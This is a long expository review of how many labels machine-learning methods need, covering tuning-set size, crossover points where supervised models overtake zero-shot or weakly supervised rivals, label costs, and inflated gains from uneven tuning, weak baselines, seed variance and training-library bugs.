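The two papers are compatible. Perez and colleagues showed that a few labels often can't identify the best prompt, and Schick and Schütze showed that some methods don't need to identify it. But default settings work only if the new task resembles earlier ones. On a hate-speech task in the RAFT benchmark, PET scored 48.3, compared with 52.6 for GPT-3 and 72.2 for people. Without a labelled development set, Schick and Schütze couldn't tell whether other settings would have done better.

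### How many labels reliable tuning needs

On SVHN, a benchmark of photographed house numbers, the papers that Oliver and colleagues criticised had 1,000 training labels and about seven times as many for validation. To estimate how many validation labels reliable tuning takes, Oliver and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent measurements is likely to be from its true value. If a method's accuracy is measured on n independent examples, the chance that the measurement is off by p or more is at most 2e^(−2np²). For 95% confidence, this chance should be 0.05, which gives

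n = ln(2/0.05) / (2p²) = ln(40) / (2p²) ≈ 1.844 / p²

Measuring accuracy to within one percentage point (p = 0.01) therefore takes about 18,400 labels, which Oliver and colleagues round to "nearly 20,000". Measuring it to within five points takes about 740.

These figures are conservative because the inequality holds for any true accuracy. If a method is right about 90% of the time, the normal approximation gives about 3,460 labels to measure its accuracy to within one point and 140 to within five. But tuning compares many settings, and each one is another chance for a misleading result. To be 95% confident that the measured accuracies of 100 settings are all within five points of their true values, the same inequality requires ln(4,000) / (2 × 0.05²), or about 1,660 labels.

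Choosing between two settings also doesn't require knowing the exact accuracy of either. If both are tested on the same examples, only the examples that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. If these make up 5% of the examples, measuring the difference in accuracy to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 1.96² × 0.05 / 0.01², or 1,900 labels.

Oliver and colleagues considered this objection and compared their methods on the same small validation sets. With 100 labels, a tenth the size of the training set, the noise was still larger than the differences between methods. Three of their methods had test error rates between 5.35% and 5.65%, so a ranking based on 100 labels was unlikely to be correct. The baseline that used no unlabelled images had an error rate of 12.83%, and 100 labels would usually be enough to detect a gap that large.

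The same reasoning helps explain why 15 labels worked for ON-LSTM and five failed for prompts. The right settings improved ON-LSTM's score by more than 12 points, and each parsed sentence contains many phrases on which to compare settings. Five factual questions provide only five answers on which to compare prompts, and many of the candidate prompts probably had similar accuracy.

### Choosing settings without labels for the task

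Some researchers have recently looked for substitutes for tuning labels. To choose the layer for a hallucination probe, Wang and colleagues estimated each layer's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which its activations vary. They chose the first layer where this number peaks, skipping peaks that come just before a further steady rise.

On five question-answering datasets with a Llama model, probes at the layers chosen by this label-free rule had an average AUROC of 0.7253. Choosing layers by the probe's error on labelled validation data gave 0.7250. A rule based on how consistent the training signal was across validation examples gave only 0.6028, even though it also used labels. On summaries written by a Mistral model, the label-free rule clearly outperformed validation error (0.771 compared with 0.712).

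Labels may still have influenced the layer-selection rule indirectly, because Wang and colleagues designed it after studying how intrinsic dimension changed across layers on their question-answering datasets. The results on summaries are therefore the more convincing test. The probes also trained on labels, so choosing their layer without labels saves only the labels that choice would have needed. A detector that trains without labels could use the rule and need no labels at all.

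*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) addresses tasks that lack suitable validation data. The researchers chose the settings that gave the greatest variance in a probe's predictions on easy examples. This rule favours probes that give a range of confidence levels, because a probe that is always confident has almost no variance. But random scores would also have high variance, so high variance alone doesn't show that the predictions are good.

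Another approach is to tune on labels from other tasks. *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (2026) held out one of six question-answering datasets as the target and chose a layer using the other five. It fitted a simple detector to 70% of the questions in each of the five, measured AUROC on the rest, and selected the layer with the highest average. It then used that layer for every label budget on the target. The choice of layer therefore used none of the target's labels, but it required five other labelled datasets.

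*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes choosing a stopping point by comparing the rewards that saved versions of a model earned on the training examples where they were most uncertain. This matched or beat choosing with a validation set. The method needs no validation labels, but the process isn't label-free because the rewards are based on human feedback or checkable answers.

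The approach would be risky if the reward were the model's agreement with itself, because that reward can rise as accuracy falls. Training on fewer problems may then be safer. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites an earlier finding that label-free training was stable with up to 128 problems but went wrong with 512 or more. A user could default to 128 problems, although researchers needed true answers to discover that this number was safe.

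### When tuning labels decide the result

Tuning labels belong in the label budget even if they are useless, because somebody had to collect them. Their effect on a comparison depends mainly on how much the score varies between settings and whether there is a good way to choose settings without labels. They matter little for a method like DIORA, which gained 1.4 points from 1,700 labels, or when a label-free rule chooses a layer equally well. They can decide the result when the label-free signal is misleading. For example, choosing ON-LSTM's settings by how well it predicted words led to bad parsing, and the majority-vote reward kept rising as the model got worse.

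If a tuning set has enough labels to train a good supervised method, a paper that uses them only for tuning can also mislead readers, because it omits its most important baseline. Zhu and colleagues made this objection to weak supervision, and the parsing results show how much it can matter. A paper that tuned ON-LSTM on 1,700 labels would report a score of 52.0, and readers would not know that an ordinary supervised parser trained on those labels could reach 81.2. With only 15 labels, the supervised parser would have done worse than ON-LSTM, so tuning was a sensible use of them.

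Settings taken from earlier work are harder to classify. A user can adopt a published learning rate without any labels, but somebody probably needed labels to find it. Perez and colleagues offer a useful rule, which is that researchers should not reuse settings that earlier work tuned on the same benchmark. Under this rule, a team may use a learning rate that worked on unrelated tasks, but not a stopping point that an earlier paper tuned on the same benchmark, even if the team never looks at the validation set.

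## How many labels a supervised method needs to overtake

The ordinary supervised parser did worse than the tuned ON-LSTM with 15 labelled sentences and better with 55. On other tasks, supervised methods need from a few dozen to several thousand labels to catch up, and some never do.

### Estimating the crossover point

Let S(n) be the average score of a supervised method with n labels, and R(n) the average score of its rival with the same label budget. The averages cover repeated draws of the labelled examples and repeated training runs. If the rival is an untuned zero-shot method, R is the same for every n. The crossover point is

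n* = the smallest n for which S(n) > R(n)

Nobody measures every n, so an experiment can only place the crossover between two tested budgets. Joining the measured points with straight lines on a logarithmic scale gives a rough estimate. If the supervised method is behind by a at n₁ labels and ahead by b at n₂, then

log n* = log n₁ + (log n₂ − log n₁) × a / (a + b)

In the invented example, a is one point and b is six, so this gives 50 × 10^(1/7), or about 70 labels, as estimated earlier.

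A small lead may be chance, so Iqbal and colleagues used a stricter rule. They resampled the training runs and test examples 10,000 times and placed the crossover at the smallest tested budget where the 95% interval of S − R was entirely above zero. On TREC, one of their datasets, which sorts questions into six types, the trained classifier's average passed that of Jev, the commercial zero-shot model, at about 765 labels by interpolation. The interval was entirely above zero only at 2,500 labels.

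Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, report the crossover of the averages and also a more cautious one that allows for variation between runs. With σ for the standard deviation across runs, the cautious crossover is the smallest n for which

S(n) − σ_S(n) > R(n) + σ_R(n)

More runs would narrow Iqbal and colleagues' interval, because the averages would be more precise, but would leave σ about the same. The cautious crossover is therefore more useful to someone who will train only once. If scores are independent and normally distributed, a single supervised run at that point has an 84–92% chance of beating a single run of the competing method.

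All these definitions work best when scores rise steadily with more labels, which they don't always do. *Train After You Measure* (2026) trained a small model to sort one user's emails by type, and its accuracy stopped improving at about 300 labels and then fell. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) handles such dips by plotting the best score reached with any number of labels up to n, since a user could always train on fewer examples. But the user would need some held-out labels to notice that fewer examples worked better.

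### The dispute over weak supervision

Weak supervision labels training texts with rules that can be as simple as "a message containing the word 'refund' is a refund request", so the labels take little effort to produce but are often wrong.

Zhu and colleagues tested five weak-supervision methods on eight English datasets, four for classifying texts, two for identifying relations between words in a sentence, and two for finding names. Every method used the same small pretrained language model, RoBERTa-base. When they chose settings with hand-labelled validation examples, all five methods were more accurate than the noisy labels they had trained on. With noisy validation labels instead, the methods were barely more accurate than their training labels and did no better than with settings chosen at random.

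Zhu and colleagues then trained directly on the hand-labelled examples, with fixed settings so that they needed no extra labels for tuning. COSINE, one of the best weak-supervision methods, used the same examples for validation. COSINE was ahead with fewer than five examples per class. With 10 per class, direct training was ahead on most of the text-classification datasets. That is 20 labels for a two-class sentiment task and 60 for TREC. On the two datasets for finding names, direct training needed 50 labelled sentences or fewer to overtake COSINE on CoNLL-03, and about 400 on OntoNotes, which has 18 types of name. Those 400 are 0.3% of the number of sentences with noisy labels that COSINE trained on.

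This crossover came early partly because COSINE could use the hand-labelled examples only for validation. Zhu and colleagues also tested a method that trained on the noisy labels first and then on the hand-labelled examples. With five hand-labelled examples per class on TREC, this method reached 84% accuracy, compared with 63% for training on the hand-labelled examples alone. With 50 per class, training on the noisy labels first added less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

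In their reply, Zhang and colleagues used the stronger rival. They first reproduced the earlier results closely, with 82% and 60% in the same TREC comparison, and found crossovers below 200 labels on four of six older classification datasets. They argued that these datasets were too easy and built a benchmark from harder ones, including Banking77 (77 kinds of customer query), Amazon31 (product reviews from 31 categories) and Claude9 (eight kinds of unfair clause in terms of service). Claude9 is unrelated to the AI model Claude.

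On Banking77, the weakly supervised model kept its lead up to 1,000 hand-made labels, the most that were available:

| Hand-made labels | Noisy labels, then hand-made | Hand-made only |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | 56.5% | 23.6% |
| 125 | 66.7% | 37.8% |
| 250 | 75.2% | 57.1% |
| 500 | 82.2% | 75.2% |
| 1,000 | 86.5% | 84.9% |

Zhang and colleagues put the crossover above 1,000 labels on both Banking77 and Amazon31, but the noisy labels helped much less on Amazon31. They added 2.5 points there with about 360 hand-made labels, 0.7 with 1,450 and 0.2 with the full 5,805, so a user might reasonably consider the methods equal long before the curves cross.

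Even with all 200 labels, the supervised model did not overtake the weakly supervised one on Claude9 in macro-F1, which gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. The supervised model scored 34.7 and the weakly supervised one 58.2. Their accuracies were almost identical, at 91.3% and 91.4%, because over 90% of the clauses belong to one class. With 25 labels or fewer, the supervised model was slightly ahead on accuracy.

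The rules also depended on labels that the curves leave out. The rule-writers for Banking77 and Amazon31 looked at 250 labelled examples per dataset, and the rule-writer for Claude9 looked at 24. On Banking77, a team with 250 examples for writing rules and another 250 for training would reach 75.2%, the same as a supervised model with 500. With the rule-writing labels included, most of the benefit disappears at about 500 labels. A team might keep more of it by using the same 250 examples for both purposes, although the experiments used separate examples for each.

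### Classes, imbalance and expertise

A task with many classes needs more labels because each class gets a smaller share of them. If Banking77's classes were equally common, a random draw of 62 examples would miss about 44% of the classes, and a classifier can't learn a class from no examples. The 209 rules that Zhang and colleagues used for Banking77 supplied knowledge about classes that such a small sample would miss. The two sides of the dispute also disagree less when labels are counted per class, because a thousand labels on Banking77 is only 13 per class, not far above the 10 that Zhu and colleagues found sufficient on simpler tasks.

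Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, used the same texts to test how the number of classes affects performance. Uppala trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, on 100 labelled examples to find personal data such as names and phone numbers. The model scored an F1 of 0.634 when it only had to mark whether something was personal data, and 0.360 when it also had to choose among 17 types. With 500 examples, the gap shrank to two points.

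Class imbalance has a similar effect. If over 90% of Claude9's clauses belong to one class, a random sample of 200 contains, on average, fewer than 20 unfair clauses across all eight kinds. That gives a supervised model little to learn from, but a person who knows the law can write a rule for a kind of clause after seeing one or two examples.

Specialist knowledge can improve the competing method without adding many labels. On ChemProt, where the task is to identify how a chemical and a protein interact, Zhang and colleagues improved the existing rules with advice from a neuroscience PhD student. On the same dataset, the same supervised model then needed 1,600 labels to overtake the rule-based method on macro-F1, up from about 800.

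### Small trained models and large prompted ones

Many users choose between training a small model on their own labels and only prompting a large one. Pecher and colleagues measured how many labels the small model needs to overtake the large one. They fine-tuned two small pretrained models, BERT and RoBERTa, on labelled examples, and prompted larger models including GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They tested each fine-tuned model over 100 runs and most of the prompted ones over 20, using from 10 labels to the full dataset.

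The table gives the crossovers between the best fine-tuned model and the best prompted one. The first number in each cell is the crossover of the averages, and the second is the cautious crossover.

| Dataset and task | Classes | Prompt without examples | Prompt with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, sentiment | 2 | 350 / 900 | 9,000 / 20,000 |
| MRPC, paraphrase | 2 | 350 / 500 | 375 / 700 |
| CoLA, grammaticality | 2 | 350 / 700 | 500 / none |
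| BoolQ, yes-no questions | 2 | 4,250 / 6,000 | 5,000 / none |
| AG News, topic | 4 | 40 / 60 | 300 / 800 |
| TREC, question type | 6 | 30 / 50 | 250 / 600 |
| SNIPS, user intent | 7 | 30 / 40 | 50 / none |
| DBPedia, topic | 14 | 40 / 40 | 50 / 100 |

Pecher and colleagues report that supervised models need 100 labels on average to overtake prompted ones. That average includes larger models that they trained to follow instructions for the task, which came close to their full performance with 10 labels. For the fine-tuned models in the table, the median crossover against a prompt without examples is 195 labels and the mean is 680. Variation between runs typically doubled or tripled the number of labels needed. On three datasets, fine-tuning never reached the cautious crossover against prompts with examples, even with all the training data.

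Tasks with two classes needed more labels than tasks with many, the reverse of the pattern in weak supervision. This is probably because these two-class tasks suit large models. Answering a yes-no question about a passage takes general language ability, which a small model can't easily learn from a few hundred examples, while a few words are often enough to identify a news topic.

A higher zero-shot score can also greatly increase the number of labels needed, even if the supervised method stays the same. Suppose the supervised method's score with n labels is S(n) = 0.90 − 0.8/√n, a typical shape for a learning curve. It reaches 0.80 with 64 labels, 0.85 with 256 and 0.88 with 1,600. Raising the zero-shot score from 0.80 to 0.88 would therefore multiply the number of labels needed by 25, and the supervised method would never overtake a zero-shot score of 0.90.

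Pecher and colleagues may have underestimated the prompted models, because they gave all of them the same prompt, developed on Mistral 7B. A separate prompt for each model could have raised both R and the crossovers. But some of the large models may have been pretrained on these public datasets, which would make the crossovers higher than on a new task.

### Whether newer models have moved the crossover

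Iqbal and colleagues ran the closest recent repeat. They compared Jev with DeBERTa-v3-large, a newer model similar to BERT, and with Qwen3.5-4B, a larger open language model to which they added a small set of trainable parameters.

| Dataset | Classes | DeBERTa overtakes Jev | Qwen overtakes Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 3 | 100–250 labels | 100 or fewer |
| Financial sentiment | 3 | 250–500 | 100 or fewer |
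| TREC | 6 | 1,000–2,500 | 500–2,500 |
| HWU64, user intent | 64 | 2,500–5,000 | 500–2,500 |
| CLINC150, user intent | 150 | Not reached | 500–2,500, narrowly |

On TREC, which both studies used, fine-tuning overtook the best prompt without examples at 30 labels in the 2024 study. The comparable figure in the 2026 study was about 765. Better zero-shot models probably explain part of this rise, but the studies also used different trained models, training schedules and prompts. The crossovers for the two intent datasets may be too high because Iqbal and colleagues gave each system only 18 to 22 possible answers, always including the right one.

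The newer trained models partly offset the rise. Qwen overtook Jev with no more than 100 labels on two datasets. With 100 labels on CLINC150, it was 2.6 points behind Jev, while DeBERTa was 76.3 points behind. Qwen can already predict classes reasonably well from their names, so it doesn't have to learn each one from scratch. DeBERTa has to learn each class from examples, and it had none for 50 of the 150 classes.

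Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, covered more tasks. They replaced the classifiers in 24 published papers with Jev, using each paper's test data and measure of success. Without tuning, Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets. On the 38 test sets where the published method had been trained on the paper's labels, Jev matched or beat it on only 4. The sample is harder than average because they chose 15 of the 24 papers as likely difficult cases.

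They then gave several methods the same 500 training labels, plus 376 to 1,000 validation labels, on 13 tasks where Jev had fallen short. Small fine-tuned models closed a median 59% of the gap between untuned Jev and the published method. Jev closed 72% after a search for better questions and with a simple classifier fitted to its answers, which makes this version of Jev supervised too. Fine-tuning the open model Qwen3.8-27B closed 97%. Pooled over the tasks, Qwen was 3.7 points more accurate than the improved Jev, and the small models were about as accurate as the improved Jev when one task with unstable training was left out.

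Uppala found that a supervised method needed fewer labels to overtake OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a specialised model that detects personal data. XLM-RoBERTa was ahead once it had 100 labels in French, German and Spanish, 500 in English and 1,000 on invented medical texts. These counts may be too low, because the scoring accepted overlapping matches from XLM-RoBERTa but required exact ones from the Privacy Filter.

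The medical result depended on which model XLM-RoBERTa was compared with. With all 3,592 training examples, it scored 0.477, slightly above the Privacy Filter's 0.464, but it never overtook GPT-4o, which scored 0.702 from a prompt.

These results suggest that small classifiers such as BERT now need more labels to beat the best zero-shot models. They often seem to need thousands, where dozens or hundreds used to be enough. But a user who can fine-tune a larger open model may still beat the zero-shot models with a few hundred labels. No study has rerun the same datasets, prompts and training procedure with old and new models, so the size of the change is uncertain.

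### What a label costs

The crossover shows when a supervised method becomes more accurate, but the extra accuracy may not be worth the cost of the labels. Suppose n labels cost c each, the supervised method makes d fewer mistakes per item than its rival, and each mistake costs v. Ignoring computing costs, the labels pay for themselves after

N = n × c / (d × v) items

If a doctor earning $100 an hour takes six minutes per label, 500 labels cost $5,000. If the supervised method then gets five more items in every hundred right than the zero-shot method, and each mistake costs $1, the labels pay for themselves after 100,000 items. At 10 cents a label, they would pay for themselves after 1,000.

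*MELABenchv1* (2025), a benchmark for the Maltese language, accounts for computing costs by dividing performance by the cost of training plus the cost of processing every item. Small fine-tuned models cost far less to run than large prompted ones, so their advantage on this measure grows with the number of items. That saving matters less when the zero-shot model is cheap. Jev's median cost in Šuppa and Kopčan's tests was $0.05 per 1,000 items, so 500 labels at 10 cents each cost as much as a million Jev classifications. Tuning was also cheap in their tests. A typical search for better questions cost $1.66, and fine-tuning Qwen took about an hour on one high-end processor.

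Weak supervision also takes labour. Zhu and colleagues point out that writing rules takes someone who understands both the subject and programming, and that labelling a few examples may be quicker. But rules can be reused more easily than labels. Zhang and colleagues applied English rules to machine-translated Chinese and Japanese requests, without writing new rules, and still found crossovers above 1,000 labels.

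The number of labels also depends on how the examples are chosen. *LabelBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that algorithms that picked informative images for people to label cut the labels needed on CIFAR-10, a standard image benchmark, to less than a quarter of the number needed with random selection. A supervised method that needs 2,000 randomly chosen labels to overtake a zero-shot one might therefore need fewer than 500 well-chosen ones. The model has to be retrained as labels arrive, which adds computing costs, but retraining only a small network on top of the main model cut the estimated cost of one set of experiments from $6,300 to $495.

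### Why a crossover does not transfer to another task

In Pecher and colleagues' study alone, the number of labels a supervised method needed to overtake a zero-shot prompt ranged from 30 to 4,250. Even on one dataset, the number can depend on how researchers measure success. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) trained a small model to rate how much politicians were grandstanding, using pairs of texts in which people had marked the stronger example. With 500 pairs, its ratings correlated better with human judgements than those of the best prompted model, but it needed more pairs to match that model on the average size of its errors.

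Two tasks with similar descriptions can also differ in what their labels mean. Šuppa and Kopčan found that the most common reason for Jev's failures was that annotators followed a rule that wasn't clear from the label's name. In one hate-speech dataset, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promoted hate groups, even without any call for violence. They gave the label to 150 test posts, while Jev applied it literally and gave it to 85. A supervised model can learn such a rule from labeled examples. If another platform used the same label literally, a zero-shot model could do well without them.

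Šuppa and Kopčan couldn't tell from a task's description whether its labels had hidden meanings of this kind, so a user has to test the methods on some of their own data. With 100 training labels and a separate test set of similar size, a user could easily detect a difference as large as DeBERTa's 76-point deficit on CLINC150. Detecting a difference of two or three points would take many more test labels, and a user without them might reasonably choose the cheaper method.

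## How much of a reported gain comes from tuning, compute or a weak baseline

A crossover point depends partly on how much effort went into tuning each method. With a badly chosen learning rate, a supervised method may need thousands of labels to overtake a rival that it could otherwise overtake with hundreds. If researchers tune one method more than the other, or measure the baseline badly, part of the gain they report doesn't come from the new method. Several groups have repeated published comparisons to measure that part.

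### A gain from tuning alone

Suppose that two methods are identical, and that each tuning trial of either one gives a score anywhere between 0.70 and 0.80 with equal probability. The chance that a single trial scores v or less is (v − 0.70)/0.10, and the chance that all k trials do is that fraction raised to the power k. The average of the best score is then

expected best of k trials = 0.70 + 0.10 × k/(k + 1)

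This gives an expected best score of 0.750 for one trial and 0.799 for 99. A researcher who runs 99 trials of the new method and one of the baseline should expect a gain of 4.9 points even if the two methods are identical. Nine trials already give 0.790, so running nine trials of the baseline instead of one would cut this false gain to 0.9 points.

The method of Dodge and colleagues extends this to any distribution of scores. With F(v) defined as before, and F⁻(v) as the share of trials that score less than v,

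expected best of k trials = Σ v × (F(v)ᵏ − F⁻(v)ᵏ)

where the sum runs over all the possible scores. The bracket is the probability that the best of the k trials is exactly v. The shape of the distribution matters as well as its width. If the scores followed a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as in the example, the best of 99 would average about 0.822, a gain of 7.2 points.

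Whether such a gain survives on new data depends on why the trials differ. If some settings really are better, the tuned system is more accurate, and anyone who adopts its settings will benefit. That doesn't show that the method is better, because the baseline might have gained as much from the same search. If all the settings are equally good and their scores differ only by luck, the gain disappears on a fresh test set. A lucky gain gets into a paper only when researchers use the same data to choose a setting and to report its score. For example, if 99 settings all had a true accuracy of 75% and their errors were independent, the best score on 500 questions would be about 4.8 points too high on average.

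Readers can rarely tell how much tuning each method had. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 random papers from a 2018 language-processing conference and found that only 10% reported the number of tuning trials. To estimate some of the missing numbers, they reran the four models from a paper on judging whether one sentence implies another. The simplest model, which measured word overlap, needed two trials for its expected best score to match the published one. The paper's proposed model needed 20. Another team's reading-comprehension model needed 55 trials, or 18 days on a graphics processor. These are rough estimates of the original tuning, because they depend on the range of settings that Dodge and colleagues searched.

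An unequal comparison can still be informative when the method with the smaller budget wins, because more tuning would only extend its lead. If the other method wins, the cause could be the method, its larger budget or both.

Equal numbers of trials don't guarantee equal effort. When Dodge and colleagues compared a neural network with logistic regression, one trial took 39 seconds on a GPU for the network and 1.56 seconds on a CPU for logistic regression. Ten trials of the network therefore took as long as 250 of logistic regression. Familiar methods also have an advantage that trial counts don't show, because researchers have learned from years of use which settings are worth trying. Dodge and colleagues concede that there may be no simple way to make a comparison fair, and they focus on getting researchers to report what they did.

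### Equal tuning for image classifiers

Oliver and colleagues gave every method and the baseline 1,000 trials. Two of the methods, the Π-Model and Mean Teacher, use unlabelled images to train a network to give consistent answers when random noise affects its processing. The table shows the network's error rate when trained on the labelled images alone, then with each method added.

| Method and dataset | Earlier papers | Oliver and colleagues |
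|---|---|---|
| Π-Model, CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | 34.85% → 12.36% | 20.26% → 16.37% |
| Mean Teacher, CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | 20.66% → 12.31% | 20.26% → 15.87% |
| Π-Model, SVHN, 1,000 labels | 19.30% → 4.80% | 12.83% → 7.19% |
| Mean Teacher, SVHN, 1,000 labels | 12.32% → 3.95% | 12.83% → 5.65% |

The Π-Model's gain on CIFAR-10 fell from 22.5 points in the earlier paper to 3.9 when Oliver and colleagues retested it. A better baseline accounts for 14.6 points of that fall, and the Π-Model's own worse performance accounts for the other 4.0. Mean Teacher's gain on the same dataset fell from 8.4 points to 4.4, although its baseline barely changed. Oliver and colleagues used a different network from the earlier papers and warn against comparing the error rates directly. So the Π-Model result is good evidence of a weak baseline, while the Mean Teacher result mainly shows that the size of a gain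 can depend on the network used.

A larger network trained on labelled images alone, with stronger safeguards against overfitting, had an error rate of 13.4% on CIFAR-10, close to the 13.13% of the best tested method that used unlabelled images. A network of the original size did better than both, at 12.09%, when trained first on ImageNet and then on 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. Removing the 252 ImageNet classes that resembled those in CIFAR-10 raised its error rate to 12.91%. This approach had no extra tuning, so it might do better still, but it gave no convincing results on the house numbers in SVHN.

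### Starting scores in reinforcement learning

A weak baseline can also make labels look unnecessary. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes several answers to each maths problem, a program checks them against an answer key, and training makes answers like the rewarded ones more likely. In 2025, several papers reported large gains from training with the answer to only one problem, with random rewards, or with the model's own confidence as the reward.

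*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) examined seven papers that reported gains from training language models with reinforcement learning. It compared the papers' scores for the models before this training with scores from the models' developers and from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025), which Prabhu also worked on. Most of the seven papers had reported much too low a score for the model before training. In quite a few cases, the model's score after training was lower than its correctly measured score before training.

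A capable model can score badly if the prompt doesn't state the required answer format clearly, the checking program fails to recognise correct answers, or a length limit cuts off the reasoning. Training then raises the score partly by teaching the model to work around these problems. Chandak and colleagues argue that better prompts and settings would have done the same without training.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported some of the most surprising results. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, and tested it on the 500 problems of MATH-500. It gave the untrained model's score as 49.4%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. The last column of the table shows the score after training minus 64.3%.

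| Reward | Reported gain | Score after training | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any answer in the right format | 16.4 | 65.8% | 1.5 |
| Random | 21.4 | 70.8% | 6.5 |
| Correct answer, one problem only | 24.4 | 73.8% | 9.5 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | 74.0% | 9.7 |
| Majority vote of the model's answers | 26.5 | 75.9% | 11.6 |
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 78.2% | 13.9 |

Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of the paper, made a similar adjustment in round numbers and noted that some of the gain remains. But the answer key seems to matter more after the adjustment, because random rewards produce 47% of the gain from correct answers with the higher baseline, down from 74% with the original.

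This subtraction mixes scores from two different test procedures. If the better procedure also added 15 points to every trained model, the original gains would be correct. That seems unlikely, because a model that has learned the format has less to gain from a clearer prompt. A partial check comes from Hochlehnert and colleagues, who retested three other models that research teams had trained by reinforcement learning from the same starting model, and scored them all by one procedure. The gains on MATH-500 were 12.2 to 15.1 points, close to the adjusted figure of 13.9 for correct answers. So reinforcement learning improved this model, but by about half as much as the original baseline suggests.

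*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), another of the seven papers, reports that training on one problem raised a smaller Qwen maths model from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500, and from 17.6% to 35.7% on average over six benchmarks. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same model before this training at 51.7% on MATH-500, and their scores for the six benchmarks average 25.0%. With these starting scores, the gain shrinks from 37.6 to 21.9 points on MATH-500 and from 18.1 to 10.7 points on average. That is still a large gain for one labelled problem, and it brings the model to about the level of the version that Qwen's developers had trained to follow instructions, which averaged 36.3% over the six benchmarks.

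Wang and colleagues accept part of the criticism in a later version of their paper. They attribute much of the gain from training on some single problems to better formatting, and find that formatting explains a similarly large part of the gain from training on the full dataset. *No Free Lunch* (2025) also found that, with rewards that come from the model itself, the gains in the first 20 training steps came mainly from answers in the correct format.

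Shao and colleagues kept their main figures in a revision of February 2026, but warned that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models may not reflect real improvements in ability. In an earlier follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, they reported that their results held across several prompts. They also found that surrounding each question with meaningless placeholder text raised the untrained model's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over the default prompt, beating the prompt that Hochlehnert and colleagues used. This supports the team's view that the model is unusually easy to improve, but it also supports the critics, because changing the prompt gained almost as much as training with random rewards. Measuring what training added therefore requires a separate prompt search for the untrained model.

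Researchers still disagree about why random rewards work. Shao and colleagues point to a rule in the training algorithm that limits the size of each update and can favour habits the model already has. Their Qwen model reasoned by writing computer code in 65% of its answers before training with random rewards and in over 90% afterwards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews two competing explanations: that the model had seen the test problems before, and that it was already strong enough. The review treats the question as open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and algorithm settings.

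The effect also seems limited to certain models and tasks. Shao and colleagues often found no gain from such rewards with models from the Llama and OLMo families. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several of the surprising claims across models and subjects, and found that they mostly held only where the model could already solve the problems given several attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning with accurate rewards also worked on harder tasks. A result from one strong model is therefore weak evidence that labels are unnecessary in general.

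### Luck, temperature and hardware

A starting score can be several points off even when measured honestly. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which determines the computer's random choices. Scores on small benchmarks had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

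Scores also depend on how a model is run and tested. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, changed scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computer clusters changed them by up to 8 points. Switching between two testing programs changed one model's score by 4.5 points but had no effect on another's.

These variations give researchers more chances to pick a lucky result. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the AIME 2024 scores of one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, had a standard deviation of 4.8 points. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of ten seeds will typically be about seven points above the average. A team that compared its own best seed with its rival's average could therefore report a seven-point gain even if the two models were equally good.

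Several published gains for versions of this model were not reproduced in a retest. Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but in the retest their three models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the model they started from. One other model, DeepScaleR, was still clearly ahead, at 37.0%.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend using at least ten seeds on small benchmarks and tuning the temperature and similar settings separately for each model. Using the same temperature for every model favours whichever model that temperature happens to suit.

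### Bugs in the baseline's software

Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced a series of weak baselines to faulty software rather than to tuning or testing. Reasoning models are usually trained in two stages, first with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions and then with reinforcement learning. Several teams had developed methods that mix the two stages, and reported better results than either fine-tuning alone or the usual sequence.

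The larger bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, training software often splits a batch of examples into smaller pieces, adds up the adjustments from each piece, and then updates the model. In one memory-saving mode, DeepSpeed passed on only the adjustments from the first piece. The program still ran normally, and the bug had been there since September 2024.

The second bug was in another library, OpenRLHF, which averaged errors within each piece of a batch and then averaged those averages, even though pieces can differ in their number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Suppose one piece has 100 tokens with an average error of 2.0, and another has 900 tokens with an average error of 1.0. The correct average over tokens is 1.1, but the bug gives 1.5 because each token in the short piece counts nine times as much as a token in the long one.

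Limozin and colleagues trained the baseline with each bug fixed in turn and averaged its scores over six benchmarks. They ran every version three times.

| Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both bugs present | 48.3 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| DeepSpeed fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| Separate software without the bugs | 53.8 |

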